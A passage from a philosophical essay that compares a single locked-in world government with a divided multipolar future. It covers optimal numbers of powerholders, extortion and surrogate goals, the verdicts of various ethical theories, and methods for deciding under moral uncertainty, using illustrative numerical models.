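| 10,000 | 43% | 43% |
| 100,000 | 50% | 45% |
| 1,000,000 | 50% | 18% |
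| 10,000,000 | 50% | 0.002% |

The best number in this example is about 27,000. Adding members to a small group is worth the risk because the group probably has no bodhisattva yet, so it has little to lose from a destroyer. Once the group is large enough that it almost certainly has a bodhisattva, another member mostly adds danger. Forethought guesses that the rate of destroyers is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100 million, which puts the best number at about 10,000.

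This calculation assumes that one person could destroy everything. If the others would probably stop that person, as Forethought expects, the decline at the bottom of the table would begin much later or not at all.

### How far to trust the range

Forethought combines these models and estimates that the best number of powerholders is between 10,000 and a million. That is between one in 800,000 and one in 8,000 of the people now alive.

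The range depends on guesses about how common bodhisattvas and rivals are, which nobody has measured. If each were one in a million, 10,000 powerholders would achieve only about 1 per cent of the possible value, instead of 43 per cent. The models also assume that any two powerholders differ as much as two randomly chosen living people, but people who seize power together usually have more in common. If 100,000 powerholders belonged to a hundred groups, each made up of like-minded people, they would count as only a hundred powerholders, and the expected share would fall from 50 per cent to 1 per cent.

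The author also assumes that the right moral view is linear, but thinks a view with diminishing returns would probably strengthen the case for diversity. The models leave out the unfairness of concentrated power and the kind of people who tend to seize it, so the author's best guess is that the ideal number is higher than the range suggests. The case against rule by a handful of people seems much stronger than the case for preferring 10,000 to a million, or the reverse.

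### Threats

Bargaining can also reward bad behaviour. Ord notes that someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat in the hope that others will pay them to stop. If Bob cares about animals and Alice does not, she could go further and threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless he gives her his resources. Whether or not Bob gives in, he may think the world would have been better without Alice.

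A singleton has no equal that could threaten it. Many powerholders with different values could extort one another, and those with good values may be at a disadvantage because they are less willing to make threats. The law could forbid extortion, but MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that everyone would agree on a stable rule that stopped all destructive threats. Part of the difficulty is that threats resemble ordinary bargaining. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that the payoffs have the same structure, since both sides do better if the victim gives in than if the threatener carries out the threat.

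Extortion does not always work. In an example from *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, Alice and Bob each have $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's savings but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If Bob pays, she gains twice what pressing the button would cost her. If he refuses and she presses it, he loses ten times what she asked for and 20 times what she loses. The post suggests that extortion works well only when all these comparisons favour the threatener. If Bob could retaliate by destroying all of Alice's money, she would be risking $10,000 to gain $1,000, and her threat would look foolish.

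If everyone could predict everyone else perfectly, nobody would need to carry out a threat, because Alice would threaten Bob only if she knew he would pay. But a reader of *Research priorities for preventing threats* suggests that Alice could deliberately avoid finding out whether Bob had vowed never to pay. If he had, both might be stuck with their commitments, and Alice would carry out the threat.

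Even rare harm of this kind could cancel most of the benefit of trade. Suppose powerholders use 99 per cent of resources well and 1 per cent to carry out threats. If good and bad uses count equally, the future is worth 99 − 1 = 98 out of 100. If a unit of resources spent on harm is a hundred times as bad as a unit spent well is good, the future is worth 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than an empty universe. Someone who gives suffering this much weight might prefer a singleton that wastes most of space over a rich world of traders with a small risk of executed threats.

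A coalition could make threats less harmful by punishing extortionists, as states do now. Powerholders who shared more values would also find it harder to hurt one another without hurting themselves, but making them more alike would give up some of the benefits of diversity.

Another proposal would leave threats in place but make them less harmful. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Alice threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business. Bob tells his AI negotiator to treat Alice burning $100 as equally bad. Alice can then threaten to burn her money instead, with the same chance of getting her way, but Bob loses nothing if she carries out that threat. In tests of language models on 101 scenarios, telling a model to adopt the extra goal worked much less well than training it to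 do so, or having it translate the new threat into the ordinary one before responding. Alice would also have to believe that the agent really cared about her burning the money, and she might need some further reason to choose the harmless threat.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, study agreements that leave both sides better off however they would have handled a conflict. In their example, two players can each dare or swerve. Each gets −9 if both dare and 3 if both swerve. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. Each may expect to win by daring, so they may be unable to agree on a compromise. Instead, they agree to play the same game with every payoff halved and then raised by 2.5, so −9, 1, 3 and 5 become −2, 3, 4 and 5. Since the incentives are the same, they should play as they would have before,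 but nobody does worse and a clash is far less harmful.

They can produce these payoffs by making binding promises about what they will do in the real conflict. For instance, if both write "dare" on a piece of paper, they hold a lottery with a 5 in 12 chance of a real clash, and otherwise both swerve. The agreement is useless if either can ignore the result.

### People and powers

The range of 10,000 to a million refers to people who share control, not independent powers. A hundred rival dictatorships might have only a hundred powerholders, while a world republic could have a million or more. So in the models, a singleton can be better than a competitive world if the singleton's citizens really control it and can make deals with one another.

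These arguments give little support to unrestrained competition. The auction works only if owners can keep what they buy, and a rival who could seize a bodhisattva's galaxies would have no reason to bid for them. Shared goods need enforceable contracts or taxes. Forethought therefore prefers one government, or a fairly small number of them, with power spread widely among the people. It warns against splitting the world into millions of independent polities with no way to make them contribute to shared goods.

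A shared government could also waste the benefits of diversity. A majority with no interest in distant galaxies might forbid anyone to settle them, even though a minority cared about little else. To prevent this, the rules would have to let minorities buy or bargain for what they value most instead of putting every question to a majority vote.

Even a value-locked singleton could gain from trade if enough people helped write its constitution. For example, 100,000 founders with different values might divide the galaxies, agree on some shared goods and outlaw extortion before locking the terms permanently. Their settlement would probably be much better than one imposed by a single randomly chosen ruler, but nobody could renegotiate it if a later generation discovered a moral good that all the founders had missed.

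## The comparison under different ethical theories

In a value-locked singleton, the whole future depends on whether the founders were right, while a multipolar world spreads that risk across many sets of values. Whether spreading the risk is wise depends on what makes an outcome good. A simple model shows how the answer changes between ethical theories, using illustrative figures because nobody has measured the real ones.

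### One stake or a hundred

Suppose a singleton has a 10 per cent chance of having the right values. If it has them, it uses every resource well and the future is worth 1. Otherwise the future is worth 0. In the divided world, 100 blocs each control a hundredth of all resources, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of having the right values. The blocs don't trade, and their rivalry wastes a share d of all resources.

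On a linear view, the singleton has an expected value of 0.10 and the divided world has an expected value of

0.10 × (1 − d)

On average, ten of the hundred blocs have the right values, so a tenth of whatever survives the rivalry goes to good use. If rivalry wastes half of everything, the divided world is worth 0.05. Division brings no benefit on this view, and any waste makes the divided world worse than the singleton.

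Now suppose value rises as the square root of the resources that are well used, so that using a tenth of them well is already worth 0.32. The singleton is still worth 0.10, because it gets everything or nothing. If K blocs have the right values, the divided world is worth

√((1 − d) × K / 100)

K will usually be between 5 and 15. The expected value is about 0.31 without waste and 0.22 if rivalry wastes half of everything. The singleton is better only if waste exceeds about 90 per cent.

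The divided world does better because it spreads risk. On the square-root view, using all resources well is only about three times as good as using a tenth of them well, so a 10 per cent chance of using them all well is worse than near certainty of using a tenth well. The chance that all 100 blocs have the wrong values is about 1 in 38,000.

This gain vanishes if the blocs all make the same mistakes. If they grew out of one culture, or all relied on the same AI advisers, they might all be right or all be wrong. The divided world would then be worth 0.10 without waste, the same as the singleton, and 0.07 with half wasted.

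Selection could also remove the gain. If blocs with the right values always lose to their rivals, the divided world ends up worth nothing. Weaker selection can leave some of the gain. If it cuts each bloc's chance of having the right values from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, the divided world is still worth about 0.13 without waste. At 1 per cent it is worth about 0.08, which is less than the singleton.

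Someone with a linear view of outcomes might still dislike gambling with the future. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, discusses a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that allows people to give bad outcomes more weight than their probability would. One version values a gamble at the average result of the worse of two independent tries. The singleton is then worth 0.01, because both tries must succeed, while the divided world is worth about 0.08 without waste. Buchak argues that we should be very cautious when we act for future people, since we don't know what risks they would accept. Mogensen objects that this reasoning starts from each affected person's prospects, and people who might never exist have no well-defined prospects.

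### MacAskill's estimates

The model's 10 per cent is arbitrary, but MacAskill has reached similar figures for a related quantity, the expected value of the future if humanity survives, as a share of the value of the best feasible future. He put it below 1 per cent in his book *What We Owe the Future*. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* reports that he moved closer to 10 per cent after meeting some of the arguments about moral convergence and trade, then settled on 5 to 10 per cent after studying them further. In a comment on *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival*, he gives the figure as "only 10% or less".

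On this scale, a future is worth 10 per cent if having it for certain would be exactly as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. A future can score low without being bleak. *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* points out that our world with all its pain removed might still achieve only a tiny fraction of what a great future could.

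In *Better Futures*, a collection partly written with Moorhouse, MacAskill (2025) explains how the figure could be so low. The value of a future may be the product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, so a very low score on one factor makes the overall value low. If there are five independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the average factor is 0.5 but the average product is only 0.03. A future better than 99.99 per cent of the others, which is MacAskill's standard for the best feasible future, scores about 0.64. The average future therefore achieves about 5 per cent of the best feasible value.

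*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that with hundreds of factors, the model makes the average future worth perhaps 10⁻²⁰ of a near-best one. The objection is fair if "near-best" means close to a perfect score on every factor, but as the number of factors grows, even the luckiest futures fall far short of that. With 100 factors, the average future is still worth about a tenth of the one-in-ten-thousand outcome. The model's assumption that the factors are independent is the more serious weakness, because people trying to create a good future would work on all of them at once.

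MacAskill's estimates cover every future in which humanity survives, so they are not estimates of a singleton's chance of having the right values. He and Moorhouse think concentrated power makes it less likely that anyone in charge holds the right view. If that lowered the singleton's chance to 4 per cent while each bloc's stayed at 10 per cent, the divided world would have the higher expected value on a linear view, 0.05 against 0.04, even if it wasted half of everything.

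### Total utilitarianism

Total utilitarianism is a linear view, so the model seems to favour the singleton. But the model gives no value to blocs with the wrong values, and they might still be full of people who enjoy their lives. Let q be the value that such a bloc gets from a unit of resources, as a fraction of what the best use would produce. If its people's lives are worse than nothing, q is negative. The divided world is then worth

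(1 − d) × (0.10 + 0.90q)

If half of everything is wasted, the divided world is better than a singleton worth 0.10 when q is above about 0.11. The divided world is worse than an empty one when q is below −0.11.

A singleton with the wrong values might also be full of happy people. If it also gets q from each unit of resources, the singleton is worth 0.10 + 0.90q, and waste again makes the divided world worse whenever that total is positive. A total utilitarian should therefore prefer rivalry only if it gives people better lives than a mistaken singleton would, by enough to make up for the waste. Hanson's cheerful ems would be a reason to favor competition if the likely alternative were a singleton that left most of space empty, but not if the singleton filled space with equally cheerful ems.

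None of this would matter much if the best use of resources were vastly better than an ordinary happy life, because q would then be close to zero. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the best use is likely to be that much better. They quote Bertrand Russell, who wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

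*Beyond Existential Risk* is more doubtful. It offers a choice between ten years as good as the best moments of your life, and three days of the best possible experience followed by neutral experience for the rest of the ten years. Three days is a little less than a thousandth of ten years, so anyone who prefers the first option seems to deny that the best possible experience is a thousand times better than the best they have known. However, people may be unable to imagine what they are rejecting. A predator could end an ancestor's chance of having children within minutes, but nothing could improve that chance as much in the same time. Evolution would therefore have favored extreme pain more than extreme joy, and designed minds might feel joys that no human has felt. These considerations leave q very uncertain, so the total utilitarian's verdict is very uncertain too.

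Critical-level views are also sensitive to how long people live, because a life adds value only if its total wellbeing exceeds a threshold. Hanson expects short-lived copies to do much of the ems' work. If an 80-year life has a wellbeing of 100, then 29,200 equally happy copies that live for one day each also have a combined wellbeing of 100, so a total utilitarian is indifferent between them. With a threshold of 5, the long life adds 95 to the value of the world, while the copies together subtract 145,900. Mogensen concludes that Hanson's future would be "a moral catastrophe" on such a view. A singleton could also create short-lived minds, but competition wouldn't force it to.

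### Bounded views

If the ceiling on value is low enough for one bloc to reach with its own resources, the case for division is even stronger than on the square-root view. The divided world almost certainly reaches the ceiling and is worth nearly 1, compared with the singleton's 0.10.

This assumes that the ceiling applies only to what our own civilisation adds. It might instead apply to the whole universe, and alien civilisations may already have brought total value close to it. Suppose value is the square root of all well-used resources, we have one unit of resources, and aliens use 10,000 units well. Using all our resources well raises total value from 100 to about 100.005, while using a tenth of them well raises it to about 100.0005. A 10 per cent chance of the first result is worth almost exactly as much as the second for certain, so spreading the risk gains almost nothing.

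Applying the ceiling only to our own contribution avoids this, but it can lead someone to prefer one option even though another gives at least as good a chance of reaching each possible level of value in the universe, and a better chance of reaching some. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider this a major problem. A bounded view therefore strongly supports division only for people who think the value of our future doesn't depend on what happens elsewhere.

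Suppose the singleton and each of the blocs also have a 1 per cent chance of being cruel. The divided world is then nearly certain to contain a good bloc, but has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one cruel bloc. If good and bad each have a limit that a single bloc can reach, and we subtract the bad from the good, the divided world is worth about 1 − 0.63 = 0.37 and the singleton is worth 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. The singleton becomes the better option once the worst is more than about 1.4 times as bad as the best is good. If the worst is twice as bad, the divided world is worth about −0.27 and the singleton 0.08.

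We could instead subtract all the suffering from all the wellbeing, then apply the ceiling to the result. The divided world would then do very well, because ten good blocs would easily outweigh one cruel one. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out an odd consequence of this method. If good and bad were exactly balanced across millions of galaxies, one more happy solar system could raise the value of the future from zero to most of the maximum.

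Some bounded views cap how much happiness can add to a future's value, but not how much suffering can subtract from it. According to *Beyond Existential Risk*, our civilisation could reach about 10²² star systems. If a utopia around one star is already near the cap, a hell around every reachable star would be more than 10²² times as bad as that utopia is good. On these views, the comparison between multipolar and singleton futures depends almost entirely on which risks more suffering.

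Variety-sensitive views such as the Saturation View also give diminishing returns to more of the same, so they can favour spreading the risk. They give another reason for division if the good blocs create different kinds of life, but if all ten blocs create the same kind, a singleton that valued variety would do better.

### Average views

On an average view, the better world is the one with the higher average wellbeing, however many people live in it. The average has to include the background population, meaning everyone who exists whatever we do, so the view does not necessarily favour a comfortable singleton over a crowded competitive world. Mogensen explains that when the background population is large enough, an average view behaves like a critical-level view whose threshold is the background average.

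Suppose a trillion creatures already have an average wellbeing of −1. A singleton would add ten billion people with a wellbeing of 50, and a competitive world would add a trillion ems with a wellbeing of 1. The singleton raises the overall average to about −0.5 and the competitive world raises it to 0, so the competitive world is better. If the existing creatures' average were 2 instead, the singleton would raise the overall average to about 2.5, while the competitive world would lower it to 1.5.

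Most creatures that have lived on Earth were wild animals, and Mogensen thinks it quite possible that their lives were bad on average. Alien life might be better or worse. The verdict of average views therefore depends on facts about distant planets that we may never learn, which seems a good reason to distrust these views here. They also imply that adding people to a world of terrible suffering would improve it if the new people suffered slightly less than those already there.

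### Suffering-focused views

A negative utilitarian counts only suffering. In the model with a 1 per cent chance of cruelty, the singleton and the blocs are expected to devote the same share of their usable resources to cruelty. Waste then counts in the divided world's favour, because wasted resources cannot support victims. But rivalry could cause suffering of its own, through miserable workers or threats that somebody carries out. If rivalry wastes half of all resources and uses a share m of the rest in these ways, the expected share that goes to suffering is

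0.5 × (0.01 + m)

This exceeds the singleton's 0.01 if m is above 1 per cent. A strict negative utilitarian who expects competition to make even a few per cent of workers miserable should therefore prefer the singleton, unless its chance of being cruel is much higher than 1 per cent.

Most people who give suffering extra weight also count happiness. In draft work that he mentions in *Better Futures*, MacAskill estimates that, given moral uncertainty, suffering should get about 4 to 10 times as much weight as happiness. On a linear view, those weights make the singleton worth between 0.06 (0.10 − 0.04) and 0 (0.10 − 0.10). If half of everything is wasted and m is 1 per cent, the divided world is worth between 0.01 and −0.05.

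A related view, the procreation asymmetry, holds that adding a miserable person makes the world worse but adding a happy one does not make it better. Mogensen shows that this view need not favour the future with fewer miserable people, although it seems to. Suppose Ann is the only person and her wellbeing is 5. Adding Ben and Cara with 1 each is neutral, so the world with Ann alone is not better than the world with all three. If Ben's wellbeing then falls to −1 and Cara's rises to 5, the world seems to improve, because Cara gains more than Ben loses. The world with Ann alone is therefore not better than this one either, although Ben is miserable in it. Someone who accepts the asymmetry may have to conclude that neither of two futures is better, even if one contains more misery.

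### Perfectionism

Perfectionists value excellence in pursuits such as art, science and politics, whether or not it makes anyone happy. Suppose only the highest achievement counts, and a bloc with the right values could reach it with a hundredth of all resources. The divided world is then almost certain to reach it, while the singleton has a 10 per cent chance. This is the divided world's largest advantage in the model, but it disappears if the greatest achievements need more resources than one bloc has.

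The philosopher Thomas Hurka thinks averages are a more plausible guide to excellence than totals. Mogensen gives the example of Francis Ford Coppola, whose career might have been a greater achievement if he had retired in 1980, after *Apocalypse Now*. On an average view of excellence, ninety mediocre blocs would pull down the average of a world with ten excellent ones, and the divided world would lose its advantage. Hurka also suggests that the first instance of an achievement is the most valuable and that repetitions eventually add nothing. A hundred blocs that each proved the same theorem in secret would then achieve little more than one.

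Competition might encourage effort that a comfortable singleton would not, but it might also produce minds that are excellent only at winning. Under one version of perfectionism, this would not be a loss, because excellence is the full development of a creature's own nature. A mind that had evolved to care only about work would not fall short by ignoring music. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, and perfectionists who fear competition need a standard of excellence that does not depend on the nature of the minds competition produces.

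### Rights and people already alive

On views that give weight to rights, how people bring a future about matters as well as what it contains. A ban on permanently taking away descendants' power to decide would apply even to a locked singleton with a 90 per cent chance of having the right values. The ban would also apply to competition that no one could stop, so it favours a competitive future only while the rivals could still agree to restrain their competition.

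Someone who cares mainly about people now alive will look first at the transition. Suppose that uniting the world by force has a 10 per cent chance of causing a war that kills a billion people, and that leaving it divided has a 2 per cent chance of causing one that kills four billion. The expected deaths are 100 million and 80 million, so by this standard division is better, regardless of what happens in the distant future. If the world could be united peacefully, unification could easily be better instead. The distant future would matter more if people now alive could expect to live to see it.

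Others value existing things as well as existing people. The philosopher G. A. Cohen defended a bias towards keeping what is valuable even when something better could replace it. On this view, competition that replaced humanity with happier minds would involve a loss. A singleton could protect people, languages and forests from being outcompeted, but one that rebuilt the universe to maximise wellbeing would also destroy them. Mogensen adds that Cohen did not extend this bias to unjust arrangements, so it would not cover everything that a locked singleton might preserve.

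| Theory | Favoured future | Deciding assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Singleton, unless lives under rivalry are much better than under a mistaken singleton | How good the lives of competitive minds are |
| Critical-level views | Singleton | Rivalry produces many short or barely good lives |
| Bounded, with a low ceiling on our own contribution | Divided world | The blocs' mistakes are independent, good values survive selection, and suffering does not weigh much more than happiness |
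| Bounded, with a ceiling on the whole universe | Same as total utilitarianism | Other civilisations already supply most of the value |
| Variety-sensitive views | Divided world | Good blocs create different kinds of life |
| Average views | Either | How well off everyone else in the universe is |
| Suffering-focused views | Singleton, if it is unlikely to be cruel | How much misery rivalry causes |
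| Perfectionism, counting only the peak | Divided world | One bloc has enough resources to reach the peak |
| Perfectionism, counting the average | Singleton, if its comforts do not end striving | Whether rivalry raises or narrows achievement |
| Rights | Divided world | Rivals can still agree to restrain competition |
| Priority for people now alive | Either | Which transition is safer |
| Conserving what exists | Singleton | It protects existing things instead of replacing them |

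## The comparison under moral uncertainty

Few people are sure which of these theories is right, so most have to choose between the futures while in doubt. The linear and square-root views from the simple model illustrate the problem. If rivalry wastes half of everything, the singleton scores 0.10 and the divided world 0.05 on the linear view, while on the square-root view they score 0.10 and 0.22. Someone who finds both views plausible has to choose between the futures based on these four numbers.

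According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, some philosophers hold that what we ought to do depends on the true moral principles, whatever we believe about them. This view gives little guidance to people who don't know what the true principles are.

### Three ways to decide

The simplest method is to act on the theory that seems most likely to be true. Someone who thinks the linear view is 60 per cent likely to be true would choose the singleton.

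This method goes wrong when a view comes in several versions. Suppose someone has 40 per cent credence in the linear view and divides the rest equally between square-root, cube-root and fourth-root views. The linear view is the most likely single theory, so the method recommends the singleton, even though this person is 60 per cent sure that the divided world is better. They could instead choose the option most likely to be right, but both methods ignore how much is at stake. A 51 per cent chance that an option is slightly better would outweigh a 49 per cent chance that it is a moral catastrophe. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson, who had defended acting on the most likely theory, gave it up in 2022 because it can lead people through a series of choices that is worse in expectation than some alternative according to every theory they find plausible.

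A second method treats moral uncertainty like any other uncertainty. It multiplies the value each theory assigns to an option by the credence in that theory, adds the results, and picks the option with the highest total. This accounts for how much is at stake under each theory, but it requires a common scale for comparing value across theories.

The third method is a parliament of moral theories. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord 2021) develops this idea, which Bostrom first suggested in 2006. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates bargain, propose compromises and vote. They expect the winner to be drawn by lottery, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to offer the minority something. But the parliament adopts the option with the most votes, to avoid an unlucky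 draw.

### Putting the theories on one scale

If p is the credence in the linear view, the second method gives the singleton 0.10 whatever p is, and gives the divided world

0.05p + 0.22(1 − p)

The divided world is better until p passes about 0.7.

This calculation assumes that the best future is better than an empty one by the same amount on both views. We could instead assume that one bloc using its hundredth of all resources well is equally good on both views. That outcome scores 0.01 on the linear view and 0.1 on the square-root view, so we would have to multiply all the linear view's scores by ten. With even credence in the two views, the singleton then scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.55, and the divided world scores 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.22 = 0.36.

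| What the two views have in common | Credence in the linear view above which the singleton is better |
|---|---|
| The value of the best future compared with an empty one | 71% |
| The size of the gap between these two options | 50% |
| The value of one bloc's resources, used well | 19% |
| The value of one galaxy out of 20 billion, used well | 0.002% |

So the verdict depends on the scale, and philosophers disagree about how to choose one. Looking for common ground, as in the last two rows, works best for theories that value the same things, and it is hard to see what a utilitarian and a Kantian would share. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed making the gap between the best and worst available options equal across theories, as in the second row. Greaves and Ord point out in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology* that when there are only two options, this removes any difference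 in stakes between the theories. It also changes the scale from one choice to the next, which can again produce a series of choices that every theory rates as worse than an alternative. A third school holds that all moral theories already use a single scale, but this does not tell us how the linear and square-root views compare on it.

The last row of the table shows why many people distrust the second method. A credence of about one in 60,000 in the linear view would be enough to decide the matter. Greaves and Ord show that this is a general pattern. As the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected value increasingly favours what total or critical-level views recommend, even for people who think those views unlikely. Greaves and Ord have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject the method.

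Choices about the long-run future involve more lives than almost any others, so the effect should be strong here. But it does not settle the comparison, because total utilitarianism could favour either future.

The theories may also disagree less than they seem to. In a well-populated universe, a square-root view applied to the whole universe agrees with the linear view, and Tarsney and Thomas (2024) show in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* that many other theories likewise agree with some additive theory. Suppose someone splits their credence evenly between the linear and square-root views, and thinks the square root is equally likely to apply to the whole universe or only to our own contribution. If the universe is well populated, their effective credence in the linear view is 75 per cent, which is enough to favour the singleton even on the scale in the first row.

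### What a parliament would choose

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, replace the imagined debate with a formula. The bargain is the option, or lottery between options, that maximises

(gain to theory 1)^p × (gain to theory 2)^(1 − p)

where p is the credence in theory 1 and each gain is the improvement over what that theory would get if the two failed to agree. When there are only two options, and failure gives each theory its worse one, the result is a lottery weighted by credence. Someone with 60 per cent credence in the linear view should give the singleton a 60 per cent chance. Newberry and Ord's parliament would simply choose the singleton, since it would get 60 per cent of the votes. Neither result improves much on the simpler methods.

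Bargaining becomes more useful with a third option. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, the third option provides 70 per cent of the value that the best option provides under each theory. The bargaining formula selects this compromise whenever each theory has at least 30 per cent of the credence.

A treaty that cut the hundred blocs' waste from a half to a tenth might be a compromise of this kind, if they could sign one. That world scores 0.09 on the linear view and about 0.30 on the square-root view. If failure to agree leaves each theory with the worst of the three options, bargaining selects the treaty unless credence in the linear view exceeds 80 per cent. The second method also ranks the treaty above the singleton at even credence, by 0.60 to 0.55, even if the linear view's scores count tenfold. The treaty would need enforcement, so it might be unavailable, but much of the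 conflict between the two theories came from considering only two options.

The result depends on what we assume would happen if the theories failed to agree. Both theories rank the treaty above unrestrained rivalry, so we could leave rivalry out when finding each theory's worst result. The formula then gives a lottery again, this time between the singleton and the treaty. Moral theories don't really bargain, so there is no fact about what would happen if they failed to agree. The third method therefore has a problem much like the second method's problem of choosing a scale.

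A parliament can also go round in circles. Imagine three equally likely theories with these rankings:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Lock | Treaty | Rivalry |
| Theory 2 | Treaty | Rivalry | Lock |
| Theory 3 | Rivalry | Lock | Treaty |

Two-thirds of the delegates prefer the lock to the treaty, two-thirds prefer the treaty to rivalry, and two-thirds prefer rivalry to the lock. If the parliament votes on two options at a time, the order of the votes decides the winner. This is especially worrying when one option is permanent, because delegates who chose the lock could never reconsider. The delegates could avoid some of these problems by settling every decision at once, but Newberry and Ord admit this would be too complicated to offer much practical guidance.

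Maximizing expected value gives a moral theory more influence when more is at stake according to that theory, but bargaining between theories can give it less. *Beyond Astronomical Waste* considers whether a morally uncertain person should give total utilitarianism less influence in our universe, as if it had agreed to trade that influence for influence in universes with far more resources. The essay acknowledges that a total utilitarian may not accept this argument.

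In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) explores a version in which each theory gets a share of the person's resources. Someone with 100 hours to spend and 60 per cent credence in the linear view might spend 60 hours campaigning for a singleton and 40 campaigning against one, and most of that effort would cancel out. The result would be better on both theories if the person spent all 100 hours on something both recommend, such as preventing extinction or keeping the decision open until people knew more.

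### How sure should people be before locking values?

Even someone certain that value is linear may not know what to fill the galaxies with. The case for locking in an answer depends on how likely that answer is to be right.

Let r be the probability that a group of founders has the right values, and suppose a future with the wrong values is worth nothing. Locking now is then worth r. If the founders keep the question open, suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a coup or gradual drift ruins everything. Otherwise there is an even chance that people discover the right values and act on them, and if they don't, they fall back on the founders' values. Staying open is worth

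0.95 × (0.5 + 0.5r)

If r, the probability that the founders are right, is 0.99, locking in their values is worth 0.99 and staying open is worth about 0.95. If r is 0.10, locking in is worth 0.10 and staying open about 0.52. The founders should lock in their values only if they are more than about 90 per cent likely to be right.

People can more easily feel 90 per cent sure of their values than be right about them 90 per cent of the time. If people who feel 99 per cent sure are right only 60 per cent of the time, staying open is worth 0.76 and locking in their values is worth 0.60.

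The ability to change course is valuable only if people act on what they learn. If a civilisation debated ethics for ever but its conclusions never influenced anyone with power, it would run the 5 per cent risk without gaining anything from it.

A locked singleton rules out other options by decree. Open competition seems to keep more of them, since rivals can unite later but a locked singleton can never divide. However, competition may also eliminate options. If the only powers that cared about music have disappeared, or the survivors cannot safely change course, nobody may be able to act on the discovery that music matters. With r at 0.10, letting competition run is better than locking now only if there is at least a 19 per cent chance that it leaves people as free to choose as they would be in this example's open future (0.19 × 0.52 ≈ 0.10).

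A self-revising singleton avoids both problems but could still lose its options through persuasion. Forethought warns that some ideas might be so catchy that almost anyone who considered them would adopt them, and that these ideas might also discourage people from thinking any further. Such an idea could spread throughout a single connected civilisation. With several powers far apart, one might see what had happened to the others in time to protect itself. This is a reason to want some separation, but not to let the powers destroy one another.

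Options can also close gradually. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a dictator who takes power for ten years, uses them to secure another twenty, and by then has AI that can make the regime permanent. It suggests delaying some decisions, for instance through a temporary ban on claiming resources in space, and requiring major treaties to lapse unless the parties renew them. Jefferson proposed something similar for constitutions. An expiry date forces people to reconsider the question, but it fails if one party has become strong enough to ignore it.

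### Diversity as a hedge

Keeping many moral views in power protects against choosing the wrong one only if the differences last and one of the views is right. If the hundred blocs' chances of being right are independent, at least one of them is almost certainly right. If the blocs all descend from five moral traditions, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being right, the probability that at least one is right falls to 41 per cent (1 − 0.9⁵).

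The right view may also be one that nobody has thought of yet. If there is a 60 per cent chance of that, preserving every existing tradition gives at most a 40 per cent chance of including the right view. A world divided permanently between today's moral views would therefore be a poor hedge. People would need to keep looking for new views, and anyone who found a better one would need enough resources to act on it.

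A singleton could also hedge by reserving a small share of resources for moral views on which a small share is enough to achieve most of the possible value. Suppose its founders have 50 per cent credence in a linear view and 50 per cent in a bounded view, both views give the best future a value of 1, and 1 per cent of all resources is enough to reach the maximum value on the bounded view. Setting aside that 1 per cent would lose 0.005 in expected value from the linear view and gain up to 0.5 from the bounded view. The founders could make this division permanent without having any rivals, but they would have to acknowledge their moral uncertainty before doing so.

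### Are futures all or nothing?

Hedging makes less sense if the value of humanity's contribution will almost certainly be near zero or near some high figure, and nothing we do could make an outcome in between likely. *Beyond Existential Risk* calls this claim Dichotomy. If it is true, improving the long-term future is mostly a matter of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom recommends this in his rule of thumb "Maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome".

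The essay considers three arguments for Dichotomy. First, any decent civilisation might eventually converge on the best way of life, but a dictator might not care what that was. Second, most survivors might reach a low ceiling on value, but without a matching limit on suffering, futures could still differ enormously in how bad they were. Third, the best use of resources might be so much better than every other use that nothing else counted, but resources could still be split between uses. If a fifth of space went to people who used it in the best way, the future would have about a fifth of the possible value.

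The essay also argues that uncertainty weakens Dichotomy. If we give some credence to all-or-nothing futures and some to futures of every quality, then overall we give some credence to middling futures. A defender could answer that the all-or-nothing theories should count for more because the best futures are vastly better on those theories. But that answer may give too much weight to unlikely theories. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory on which the best use of resources is worth 1,000, 1 per cent in one on which it is worth 100,000, and 0.1 per cent in one on which it is worth 10 million. These theories add 100, 1,000 and 10,000 to the expected value, so the least likely theory matters most, and a still more extreme one would matter even more.

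A weaker form of Dichotomy is harder to refute: perhaps most permanent mistakes would leave the future with less than a tenth of its possible value. If so, those mistakes would count as existential catastrophes, and following Maxipok would usually be right. This seems plausible on a linear view, where founders who lock in slightly wrong values might lose nearly all of that value. It is less plausible on the square-root view, where a divided world that uses only a twentieth of all resources well still achieves 0.22 of the possible value.

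Division could even support Dichotomy if there were enough independent powers. With a million blocs, each with a 10 per cent chance of having the right values, the share with the right values would almost certainly be between 9.9 and 10.1 per cent, so surviving futures would all be about equally good. People might still be able to influence more than survival, though, by changing the 10 per cent chance. On a linear view, raising it to 11 per cent before the blocs separated would do as much good as removing a 9 per cent risk of extinction.

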